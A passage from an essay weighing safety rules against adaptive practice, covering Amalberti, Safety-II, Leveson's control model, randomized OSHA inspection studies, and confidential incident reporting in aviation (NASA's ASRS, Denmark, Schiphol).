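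Amalberti also thinks that adding more of the same rules can eventually do harm. Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, divides safety into two parts:

total safety = imposed safety + managed safety

Imposed safety comes from rules, regulations and constraints, while managed safety comes from people's skill in dealing with surprises. Amalberti claims significant gains in imposed safety always reduce managed safety. One likely reason is that people who follow procedures in conditions that rarely change get little practice at anything else. *Errors and Failures* (Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues, 2007) describes errors as a normal part of work and argues that safety comes mainly from people's ability to make up for them. If this is right, a control that removes small errors also removes chances to practise recovering from them.

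The two parts of the equation have no common unit, so we can't use it to tell when one more rule would do more harm than good. On Amalberti's own chart, industries that rely on imposed safety are much safer. Fatal risk falls from about 1 in 100 for activities such as Himalayan mountaineering to about 1 in a million for the safest industries. Even if airline pilots have lost some skill at improvising, passengers have gained far more from the rules.

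Amalberti therefore gives different advice to different industries:

| Safety model | Typical work | Who has the authority | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Deep-sea fishing, emergency medicine, combat | Individual experts | Recovering from trouble and limiting the damage |
| High-reliability | Shipping, firefighting, planned medical care | The team | Recovering from trouble by adapting procedures together |
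| Ultra-safe | Scheduled airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion | Regulators | Preventing trouble |

Trawler skippers take risks because their living depends on it, but they also care about safety. In the research Amalberti describes, they asked for better tools to avoid collisions with cargo ships and for safer working conditions on the bridge. He would give them such tools and train them alongside experienced colleagues rather than impose airline-style rules.

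Amalberti says that an industry that wants to become much safer has to give up some of this freedom. It must accept limits on performance and curb individual autonomy, and its skilled workers must become interchangeable instead of acting like craftsmen. He names risks becoming harder to see as a barrier only for industries that are already nearly ultra-safe, and he advises their managers to question their own success and change strategy. His argument thus applies most strongly to a few industries that have already used rules well, and it gives dangerous industries no reason to avoid them.

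Airlines can also refuse to operate in bad conditions, while an emergency department has to treat whoever comes in. Amalberti suggests, with question marks on his figures, that the share of situations an organisation has to turn away might rise from 1% in the ultra-adaptive model to 15% in the ultra-safe one. Hospitals do both kinds of work, so he thinks no single model suits all of it. A blood bank, unlike an emergency department, can refuse any donation that fails a test.

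He also wants hospitals to work harder at rescuing patients when something goes wrong. Among European patients who died in hospital after major surgery, only 8.5% had spent any time in intensive care, compared with 61% in the United States. Overall mortality after such surgery was more than 4% in Europe and 2.1% in the United States. These figures fit his argument, but the patients and operations may have differed between the two. Rescue is also expensive, with intensive care taking up about 4% of US health spending in 2013.

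### Success and failure from the same source

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines Safety-I as managing safety by making as few things as possible go wrong. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the other 9,999. The paper proposes adding Safety-II, which means making as many things as possible go right by understanding how people adjust their work. Some safety engineers consider Safety-I a caricature, and Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that she does not recognise it from 40 years in the field.

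Safety-II rests on a distinction between work as imagined, which is the job as managers and procedure writers picture it, and work as done, which is what people actually do. For example, a guideline on headaches or asthma may run to more than 50 pages, and a doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Doctors therefore decide which parts matter for each patient.

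Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, argues that such adjustments are unavoidable. People get tired, look for easier ways to work, respond to what colleagues expect, and have to cope with changing demands and resources. A complete procedure is possible only if its writers know how the system works and can describe it before it changes. Hollnagel thinks most systems of interest no longer meet this condition. He makes an exception for machinery, which he thinks requires detailed design and meticulous instructions.

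Hollnagel concludes that success and failure have the same source. Suppose a nurse in a crowded emergency department starts treatment before reading all of a patient's notes. On most days this gets patients treated sooner. One day the unread page mentions an allergy, and the colleague who usually catches such things is on a break. The nurse worked the same way on both days, so an investigator who looks only for what the nurse did differently will find nothing. In his view, a manager who forbids the adjustment also loses the benefit it brought on all the other days.

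Studying ordinary work can improve an investigation even for someone who rejects the rest of the theory. Suppose one medication round in 10,000 goes wrong, and nurses had skipped a second identity check in 60% of the rounds that did. If they skip the check in 60% of all rounds, skipping it makes no difference to the error rate. If they skip it in only 20% of all rounds, the error rate is 3 in 10,000 without the check and 0.5 in 10,000 with it, so rounds without the check go wrong six times as often. Investigators can't tell these cases apart without looking at rounds that went well.

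Success can also mislead, as it did at Alaska Airlines. On the same figures, a nurse who skipped the check once every working day would average about 15 years between errors. An organisation that studies only what works could mistake its own drift away from safe practice for success.

Amalberti warns that staff who compensate for poor conditions can also hide how far those conditions have worsened. If nurses borrow a working pump from the next ward whenever theirs breaks, patients get their medicine and nobody files a report. Managers may then learn about the shortage only when there is no pump left to borrow. Hollnagel and colleagues would answer that managers should watch ordinary work closely enough to see the borrowing, which is probably the most useful part of their advice.

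The ratio of 9,999 to 1 is an illustration and does not describe most hospitals. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at a few percent to 10%, so hospitals have plenty of failures to study. Aviation has far fewer. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, an earlier version of the argument written for air traffic managers, puts the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at about 1 in 7 million. Failures are therefore scarcest in aviation, yet Hollnagel and colleagues name it as an industry where workers need few adjustments.

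They also claim that Safety-II makes progress easier to show, because a Safety-I organisation with no accidents has nothing left to measure. But if success just means the absence of failure, counting successes adds no information. A fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 is the same change as a rise in the success rate from 99.99% to 99.995%. Safety-II needs a separate measure of how well ordinary work is going, such as how often staff have the equipment and information they need.

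### What an organisation would do differently

Hollnagel and colleagues describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that safety can't be managed by imposing constraints on normal work. Their practical advice is more modest. They want managers to leave their desks and watch how people work, and to choose events to study by how often they happen rather than how much harm they do. They also want staff to have paid time to compare experiences, and everyone to stay alert to the possibility of failure.

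Hollnagel wants an organisation to be able to respond to trouble, monitor its own work, anticipate future threats and learn from experience. He therefore treats anticipation as part of resilience, whereas Wildavsky treated the two as alternatives.

England has put some similar ideas into practice. In 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace its Serious Incident Framework. The old framework required hospitals to investigate every incident that met a definition of serious harm. Under the new one, each hospital plans which incidents to investigate based on what it expects to learn from them. It can use quicker methods for the rest, such as an after-action review, in which staff compare what they expected to happen with what happened. Hospitals must still fully investigate some events, including deaths that were probably caused by problems in care.

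This change should help with the overload that Nichols and Wildavsky described, because investigators no longer have to repeat the same inquiry after every serious fall. It is only partly a move to Safety-II, since hospitals still mostly start by studying incidents rather than ordinary work. It also gives hospitals more discretion, which they can use to learn more or to avoid awkward investigations.

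Incident reports can't show whether the framework has reduced harm, partly because England was replacing its national reporting system in the same years. Fewer full investigations would show only that hospitals were using their new freedom.

### The evidence on harm

Advocates of a new approach have better evidence that older methods have disappointed than that their own work. Amalberti cites a Dutch study in which reviewers read 11,883 patient records from about 20 hospitals in each of two years. The share of patients who suffered an adverse event rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008. Because the reviewers measured harm independently, a greater willingness to report it can't explain the increase, though fuller notes might. The increase also doesn't show that safety rules caused the harm, since, as Amalberti points out, medicine keeps taking on more difficult work, such as surgery on patients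 over 85.

He also credits checklists and care bundles (short sets of treatments that staff always give together) with some major successes, and singles out intensive care and operating theatres as areas of progress. Both tools reduce variation, so these successes count against any general claim that safety depends on preserving variation. The successes are compatible with Amalberti's narrower view that different kinds of care need different amounts of standardisation.

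Hollnagel and colleagues base their case for Safety-II on the nature of complex work. They report no trial in which hospitals that adopted it harmed fewer patients than hospitals that did not. One fair test would be to introduce it in some hospitals earlier than in others and have outside reviewers count cases of harm in patients' records at all of them. If 5% of patients suffer harm, detecting a fall to 4% would take roughly 7,000 records in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals.

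## The case for control, and what happens when controls are added or removed

Defenders of control reply that critics misdescribe good safety engineering, which already depends on learning from small failures. They can also cite field tests that compared injuries at workplaces with and without an added control, although the effects are smaller and less certain than the defenders' confidence might suggest.

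### Safety as a control loop

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped write accident reports on the space shuttle Columbia and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, makes the engineering case. She says she does not recognise Safety-I, and argues that Hollnagel confuses workplace safety, which protects employees from injuries such as falls, with system safety, which keeps an aircraft or a reactor from failing catastrophically. She writes that system safety engineers have never believed they could foresee everything. They keep pilots in cockpits because pilots can respond to events that no procedure covers.

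Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a whole organisation, tries to keep some process within safe limits:

controller's model of the process → control action → process → feedback → controller's model of the process

A thermostat is a simple example of a control. It turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the sensor shows that the room has warmed up, so the temperature varies only within a range. Safety controls work the same way, for instance by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart or the pressure in an oil well below a dangerous level.

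The controller can act only on its model of the process, and Leveson argues that accidents often happen when that model is wrong. In one of her examples, a spacecraft's software registered a landing before it happened and shut off the descent engines. Feedback prevents such errors by keeping the model close to reality.

Large organisations stack these loops on top of one another. Regulators set standards for companies, and managers set procedures for staff, while incident reports and audits carry information back up. Leveson counts almost anything that limits dangerous behaviour as control, including interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, courts and workplace culture. The loop can break in several places:

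| Where the loop breaks | Example | Error in the controller's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody records the measurement | Alaska Airlines' mechanics did not have to write down end play readings within the limits | The nut is wearing at the expected rate |
| Somebody alters the record | Managers at Dallas/Fort Worth filed controllers' errors as pilots' errors | Controllers make few errors |
| An action takes effect slowly | A ship is slow to answer its rudder | The first turn of the wheel was too small |
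| A computer misreads the situation | The computers on an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw registered it as airborne | The aircraft is still flying |

At Warsaw, the computers blocked reverse thrust, so a safeguard made it harder for the pilots to stop the plane. Leveson thinks one of the hardest questions engineers face is whether people or computers should have the final say.

In her model, incident reports are part of the control system, so a penalty that stops people from reporting incidents damages the system it is meant to strengthen. In engineering terms, the penalties at the plant in the earlier example broke the manager's sensor, because staff who feared them reported fewer incidents. Leveson and Dekker could agree on this and still disagree about the remedy, since she would repair the feedback and keep the control. But the model doesn't show how often real organisations keep their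 feedback in working order.

A loop also measures only what somebody thought to measure, which is a problem if, as Wildavsky argued, the worst dangers are the ones nobody is looking for. Leveson relies on hazard analysis, in which engineers start from an accident they want to prevent and work backwards to the events that could cause it. This can reveal unexpected causes of a familiar kind of accident, but it helps less with a kind nobody has imagined.

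### What to do with reports of failure

Leveson and Hollnagel disagree most directly about incident databases. Hollnagel says Safety-II reduces the need for them, because an organisation can describe how a job normally goes and how much it varies, instead of storing every failure. Leveson replies that engineers learn very little from success. She quotes the civil engineer Henry Petroski, who wrote that a failed structure shows incontrovertibly what cannot be done. In aviation, analysts have used reports from pilots and controllers to find recurring mistakes, trace them to poorly designed instruments or procedures, and get the design changed before an aircraft crashed.

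Leveson is less convincing about the size of these databases. Hollnagel had complained that they easily run to several hundred thousand reports. She answers that there had been a little over 10,000 accidents worldwide since 1970, but he was writing about incidents. A scheme that receives 30,000 reports a year, as the main American one once did, will hold 300,000 after a decade.

She also concedes that hospital reporting systems in Denmark and the United States have serious problems, though she would fix them rather than do without them. She admits that managers in many poorly run workplaces expect strict obedience to procedure. Safety-I may therefore be a fair description of some factories and hospitals, even if it is unfair to aircraft designers. Hollnagel exempts machinery from his argument, so the two are partly discussing different kinds of work.

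A good control can leave people free to adapt. Leveson describes electronic prescribing systems that detect a potentially lethal dose, perhaps caused by a typing error, and prompt the doctor to confirm it. The doctor can still go ahead if the dose is intended. A hospital could also record these warnings to learn about near misses that nobody had reported.

### The missing evidence for the newer approaches

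A second critic, Cooper (2020), focuses on evidence. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, he groups Safety-II with Dekker's "Safety Differently" and a related American movement under the name New View. He argues that its ideas have spread to companies and even regulators without any peer-reviewed study showing that they reduce injuries. He cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering, the research field behind Safety-II, that did not report any that showed an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found that quantitative tests were "entirely missing".

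Cooper also doubts that measuring success would help. Australian construction companies have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to count the steps they take to manage safety, and researchers have rarely found a reliable link between these indicators and injuries. Safety-II also needs a measure of success, so it could have the same problem. But the Australian indicators mostly measured management activity, so they were a poor test of Hollnagel's idea that managers should study how ordinary work gets done.

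His other evidence is weaker. He contrasts deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide for themselves and the risk of death is very high, with research in which formal safety structures halved the death rate, and calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action. But the skippers were trying to earn a living, not applying a theory of resilience, and fishing was dangerous long before anyone proposed one. He also notes that Dekker has called for "safety anarchists", and uses a dictionary definition of anarchy to ask whether disorder can keep workers safe. But the passage he quotes describes people who resist petty rules and trust colleagues' expertise, which is much milder than disorder.

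Hollnagel and a co-author had already described Safety-II in 2012 as a new perspective rather than a new discipline or practice. A supporter could therefore argue that nobody can test it the way doctors test a drug. That would be a reasonable defence of a way of thinking, but it does not help a company decide whether to drop an existing safety programme. Dekker's own examples of good practice also look testable, such as workers being able to refuse a job when production pressure is high and managers being willing to hear bad news.

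Cooper's side also struggles to meet the demand for evidence. Cochrane's *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers* (2018), a review by an international network that assesses health research, concluded that nobody had adequately evaluated the vast majority of measures that safety textbooks, consultants and courses recommend. Cooper favours behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe one another and score how often they act safely, and calls it one of the most successful approaches in the history of the field. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies published up to 2015 and listed behaviour-based safety among the methods with insufficient or limited evidence.

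Cooper accepts several of the critics' complaints. He writes that many British safety regulations have not reduced deaths as intended, and that mines do better with a few good procedures than with a lot of bloated ones. He also describes companies that suppress incident reports or make injured workers take drug tests to shift the blame onto them. He thinks such practices cause workers to withdraw from safety, which is close to Dekker's view of what happens when managers care too much about the numbers.

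### Inspecting workplaces at random

Safety inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, often just after an accident. Inspected workplaces can therefore have more injuries than others even if inspections help. Injury rates also usually fall after a spike, so an inspection during one may seem to have caused an improvement that would have happened anyway.

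From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, which made it possible to avoid both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. At the inspected firms, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the others. The lower injury rates appeared to last for at least five years.

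The researchers knew that an inspection could change how many injuries were recorded as well as how many occurred. Most earlier studies had used the injury logs that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. Levine (2012) gave an example from the late 1980s in testimony to Congress that shared the study's title. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

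OSHA's fines show that penalties don't always silence people. A penalty for having injuries gives an employer a reason to hide them, but OSHA fined employers for hiding injuries. That gave them a reason to record injuries and produced far more information.

Levine and his colleagues therefore counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees' medical bills and part of their lost wages. They argued that inspections do not change an employer's incentives to record these claims. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out under-reporting, because many injured workers never file a claim and an inspection might affect how many file.

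The results also suggest a real reduction in harm, not just in reporting. If claims fell by 9.4% and their total cost by 26%, the average claim became about 18% cheaper. Employers who wanted to make their record look better would find it easiest to leave out minor injuries, which would make the average remaining claim more expensive. However, a few expensive claims can greatly change the total cost.

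Levine overstated the strength of the study when telling Congress that it was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The U.S. Department of Labor noted in its appraisal that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw and lost, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. The department classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". It was satisfied that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

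### A larger test with weaker data

The same researchers later studied a federal programme whose random selection was properly documented. OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates each year, and many of its local offices could not inspect them all, so software randomly chose which ones to inspect. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces listed between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures.

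| | California | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections or lists studied | 1996–2006 | 2001–2010 |
| Comparison | Matched firms | Workplaces that lost the draw |
| Source of injury data | Compensation claims | Employers' own reports |
| Estimated fall in injuries | 9.4% | 3% to 9% for serious injuries |

The range for the federal programme reflects different ways of analysing it. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept somebody off work, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and adjusting for that raises the estimate to 4%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate in its abstract, where each inspection prevented 2.4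 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Part of the difference arises because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces not chosen in the first draw. An appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows that by the third year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 24% of the others. The draw therefore changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about 54% of cases. Dividing the 3% effect by 0.54 gives nearly 6%. The published study also followed the workplaces for a year longer, which may account for some of the rest.

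The federal study had a better comparison group than the Californian one, but its data were less independent. Employers reported the injuries at their own workplaces, and OSHA used those reports to decide whom to inspect. Inspectors told employers on arrival that they had come because of the workplace's high injury rate. An employer could easily conclude that reporting fewer injuries was the best way to avoid another visit.

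OSHA took precautions against this. It audited a random sample of employers and fined those whose answers were inaccurate. Each year it also put some workplaces on its inspection list because they had reported suspiciously few injuries or had not replied at all. These measures made it riskier for employers to withhold information. But the audits compared an employer's answers with its own injury log, so they could not find injuries that workers had been afraid to report.

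The researchers focused on serious injuries, which are harder to hide, and repeated their analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records. They acknowledge that they can't observe how much bias remains. The study would understate the benefit of inspections if they mainly improved record-keeping, and overstate it if they mainly frightened employers into reporting less.

The two studies suggest that inspections have a modest benefit. They undermine the view that outside enforcement only produces paperwork, but they do not support Levine's rough estimate that government inspections across the United States might save up to $22 billion a year. He assumed that every inspection would cut injury costs by the 26% found in California, which looks optimistic given the later results.

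Neither study settles whether heavy precaution weakens feedback, because both tested a single inspection and measured injuries rather than workers' willingness to report a hazard. They also left out any safety improvements that firms made because they feared an inspection. An inspector may improve safety by spotting a hazard, explaining a rule or reminding managers to pay attention, and these would have different effects on what workers say afterwards.

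Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most injuries. It could have done nearly as well by choosing the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. Both methods rely on past injury records, so inspectors would go to the wrong workplaces if employers hid injuries.

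### Regulation on construction sites

The evidence on safety regulations for building work is much less clear. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Preventing Injuries in the Construction Industry*, a Finnish-led review by Lehtola, van der Molen and colleagues, searched for studies of what prevents injuries on building sites. In 2007, *No evidence that regulations on jobsite reduce fatal nonfatal accidents*, an article in Plumbing & Mechanical, reported that regulations had shown neither an initial nor a sustained effect.

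Cochrane's 2018 update found nine studies of new or changed regulations. Each compared injury trends before and after the change, but none included a similar group that the regulation did not cover. The average immediate effect was −0.33, where a negative number means fewer injuries, but the plausible range ran from −2.08 to 1.41. The review's most successful safety campaign had an effect of −1.82. The regulations could therefore have reduced injuries more than that campaign did, or increased them considerably, so the unclear result is not evidence that they had no effect.

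The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so an average is not very informative. Some regulations may work well and others badly. The reviewers rated all the evidence as very low quality, mainly because something else could have changed at the same time as the regulations.

Both apparent successes in the review were company programmes. One was the safety campaign, and the other was a drug-free workplace programme that cut injuries by 7.6 per 100 workers in its first year. But each result comes from a single study, and a similar regional campaign had no clear effect. A drug programme that tests workers after an injury can also discourage them from reporting minor injuries. Without a count from hospitals or insurers, it is hard to know how much of the drop in injuries was real.

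*Impact of risk mitigation strategies on non-fatal injuries in the construction sector in Qatar* used such a count, taking its injury data from a trauma centre's medical records rather than from what employers chose to report. Qatar issued eight safety laws, policies and guidelines for construction between 2013 and 2021, and both the number and severity of injuries fell, though the effects were small. The study only compared earlier years with later ones, so it can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of other changes in the industry.

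### Which controls work best

Dyreborg and colleagues looked beyond construction regulation to 100 studies of 120 safety measures across many kinds of work. Only about a third of the studies were high quality, but the general pattern was fairly consistent.

Engineering controls reduced injuries the most, especially when no one had to decide to use them. A fixed guard over a saw blade, for example, protects workers even when they are tired. Regulation and enforcement also helped, though less. The reviewers point out that a small effect can still prevent many injuries when a law covers millions of workers. Safety training did not work on its own, although it may still be necessary alongside other measures.

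The reviewers found too little evidence to judge administrative controls, audits and certification schemes. Critics of safety bureaucracy complain most about these measures, which make up a large part of heavy precaution in many organisations. The best evidence for control therefore concerns measures that Dekker and Hollnagel have little reason to oppose. A machine guard, for example, involves no forms or punishment, so it should do little to discourage reporting.

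The review can't show that audits are useless, because researchers have studied them too little. A company that wants to simplify its safety system could reasonably start by examining audits and certificates, and leave physical safeguards alone until it has good reason to think they do nothing.

### Taking controls away

If safety bureaucracy does more harm than good, removing some of it should make organisations safer, or at least no more dangerous. Cooper found no published, peer-reviewed study that tested this or any other New View claim. Critics cite histories of organisations that cut safety work or never had enough of it, and these mostly support the case for control.

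After the shuttle's first test flights, NASA declared it "operational" and assumed that routine flights would need less checking. It then reduced several of its safety and quality groups, and some safety review panels disappeared. As the shuttle aged, its budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia broke apart in 2003.

Leveson uses her control model to explain why NASA did not notice the growing danger. Successful launches raised expectations, which added to the pressure to launch more often. Because safety checks delayed launches, the checks came to look like an obstacle. Engineers also kept finding and fixing problems, which encouraged managers to think the important ones were already fixed. Since no accident followed immediately, each safety cut seemed harmless and made the next one easier to justify.

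This closely matches Dekker's account of drift, and both sides can cite it. It supports his view that success is misleading, but NASA drifted towards less safety work and fewer independent reviews. We also can't tell from it which of the lost controls would have saved Columbia, because NASA was cutting budgets, deferring upgrades and trying to keep to an unrealistic flight schedule at the same time.

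The 2010 Macondo disaster, in which the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, poses a similar problem for the critics. Dekker and Pitzer point to BP's excellent injury record beforehand, but Cooper adds that the commission that investigated the disaster found BP had no effective safety management system for its operations there. The offshore industry had successfully lobbied against a legal requirement to have one. BP could therefore have had too much bureaucracy for minor injuries and too little control over its wells.

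Testing whether a rule can safely be dropped takes more data than a company might expect. If the rule prevents as many injuries as a Californian inspection did, the company would need to record about 1,600 injuries at the sites that kept the rule, and slightly more at the sites that dropped it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, even if the sites were otherwise alike. A company that drops the rule at a handful of sites for a year and sees no increase has therefore learned very little about whether the rule was preventing injuries.

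It would also need an independent count of injuries, such as compensation claims or hospital records. Workers who have fewer rules to break may report more of their injuries, while managers who want the experiment to succeed may record fewer.

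## The case for protecting people who report, and the evidence from aviation

A fourth position is that strict rules and candid reports may be compatible if an organisation keeps reporting separate from punishment. A controller who lets two aircraft get too close must report it, but does not risk a fine or job loss by doing so. American pilots have had a version of this protection since the 1970s. Aviation also has radar and flight recorders, which can show how much people leave out of their reports.

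### Where just culture draws the line

The British psychologist James Reason helped develop the idea of just culture in the 1990s as a way to avoid both punishing every mistake and excusing everything. *Procedural justice for all* (Woodlock, 2022) quotes the definition now in European Union law. It protects front-line staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

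An honest slip is easy to tell from sabotage, but broken rules are harder to judge because people break them for very different reasons. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on Dutch aviation reporting, the Leiden University psychologist Patrick Hudson describes railway technicians who cut corners to keep the trains running. Other people don't know the rule, can't follow it in the conditions they face, or forget it while trying to save someone's life. Hudson would punish none of them. He would reserve punishment for sabotage, drunkenness, recklessness and shortcuts taken for personal benefit, such as signing off equipment without checking it.

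In doubtful cases he asks whether a significant proportion of people with the same training and experience would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. For example, in 2000 a Singapore Airlines crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Taipei. According to Hudson, other crews had made the same error, including the previous evening, but nobody had told the airport. Punishing the crew would have done little to stop others from repeating the error.

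This test can also excuse a bad habit if enough people share it. The Alaska Airlines mechanic who greased the jackscrew too quickly might have passed if his colleagues worked the same way. That would be fair to him, but someone would still have to correct how the jackscrews were greased. Hudson describes a newer version of just culture with more serious consequences for managers and supervisors who make reporting difficult.

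### Who draws it

People may not trust a line between acceptable and unacceptable acts if somebody else drew it. Hudson reports that workers tended to see an early flow chart for just culture as "ten ways to get sacked". He also warns that anyone who knows how an event ended will find it hard to believe that the person involved did not see it coming. He therefore wants the industry and prosecutors to agree on a public list of unacceptable acts before anything happens. Including prosecutors is meant to reassure the public that the industry has not gone easy on itself.

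Even people who accept the principle apply it differently. Woodlock describes a survey by Cromie and Bott at six sites of an aircraft maintenance company. Staff in North America proposed harsher discipline than staff in Europe, and engineers and managers were more lenient than operational personnel. Two mechanics who report the same mistake could therefore face different treatment under the same policy.

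Woodlock's own survey covered licensed maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, who all work under the same European rules. Engineers in Sweden felt most strongly that the reporting process was fair, while legal anxiety had the most influence in Portugal. This suggests that sharing the same rules has not produced equal trust, though a survey of perceptions can't measure how many incidents went unreported.

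### How NASA handles a report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had a similar incident about six weeks earlier, but the warning went only to people at United. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following May. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

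According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else in aviation can send a report online or by post. Two analysts, usually with long careers in aviation, screen it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they can send a warning without names to an organisation that can fix it.

The analysts then choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter to clear up details, which they could not do if reports were anonymous from the start. Afterwards, NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date, and deletes that information from its records. Analysts add the now anonymous report to a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

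The reporter keeps the strip as proof of having filed. If the FAA later finds that this person broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have become aware of it.

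ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Its annual total rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 106,087 in 2023, despite a drop to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. According to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on these reports, but it can send alerts. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to simple repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that marked closed pavement and move it nearer the runway so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway.

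NASA warns that the reports have biases that can't be fully measured, and it treats the number of reports of a type of event as the minimum number of times that event happened.

### Denmark before and after its law

*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) gives the Danish aviation regulator's account of what happened when incident reports lost their confidentiality. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the regulator to reveal what was in them. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Christensen does not mention any prosecution, so the prospect of publicity may have been enough to deter people from reporting. Danish aviation reporting gained much stronger protection in 2001.

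According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), Danish controllers also feared sanctions if they were partly to blame when aircraft came too close, so they did not report some of these cases. In 2001, the Danish parliament responded by unanimously passing a law that goes further than the American scheme.

| | NASA's system | Danish law of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Mandatory, with a fine for not reporting |
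| Deadline for protection | 10 days | 72 hours |
| Protection | No FAA fine or licence suspension | No prosecution or disciplinary action |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
| Reporter's name | NASA deletes it | Investigators must keep it secret, and can face punishment if they don't |

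Like OSHA's fines for poor injury record-keeping, the Danish fine penalizes failing to report an incident rather than the incident itself. The law also gives pilots and controllers a reason to report events that involve both of them. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too.

Even when reporters are protected, an employer can retrain a controller or take one off duty for poor performance, as long as the purpose is not to punish. Investigators at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, can also give managers a reporter's name in cases of doubtful competence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

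Reports increased quickly. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, records 3,617 reports in 2002. Reports on flight operations outnumbered the older reports they replaced by more than 75%. The increase lasted. Christensen counts 20,722 reports by late March 2007, or about 3,700 a year.

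These totals can't be compared directly with those from before the law. About 24% of the 2002 reports came from air traffic control, and many described kinds of events that controllers had not previously reported to the regulator. The increase of more than 75% in flight reports is a fairer comparison, but the Danish paper gives no earlier count. If the rise started from the low 1998 level, a 75% increase would have brought reports back to only about 88% of the 1996 level.

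Hudson quotes Naviair's head of incident investigation as saying that controllers' reports of lost separation rose from about 15 a year before Denmark's reporting law to between 40 and 50 two years after it. If the true number of losses stayed the same, controllers had previously left at least 60% of them unreported. But Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, and also issued lists of what to report, so we can't tell from these figures which change mattered most.

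The lists partly answer Dekker's objection that nobody reports what has become normal. Christensen used Alaska Airlines as a warning and presented mandatory reporting as one way of "capturing the drift". Danish controllers must report deviations from procedure whether or not they find them remarkable. But they still have to notice the deviation, and the duty to report can't reveal drift in the procedure itself, such as Alaska's longer greasing intervals.

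### The Schiphol prosecution

In the Netherlands, a criminal trial seems to have discouraged air traffic controllers from reporting incidents. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, claimed that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, according to Moxon in Flight International.

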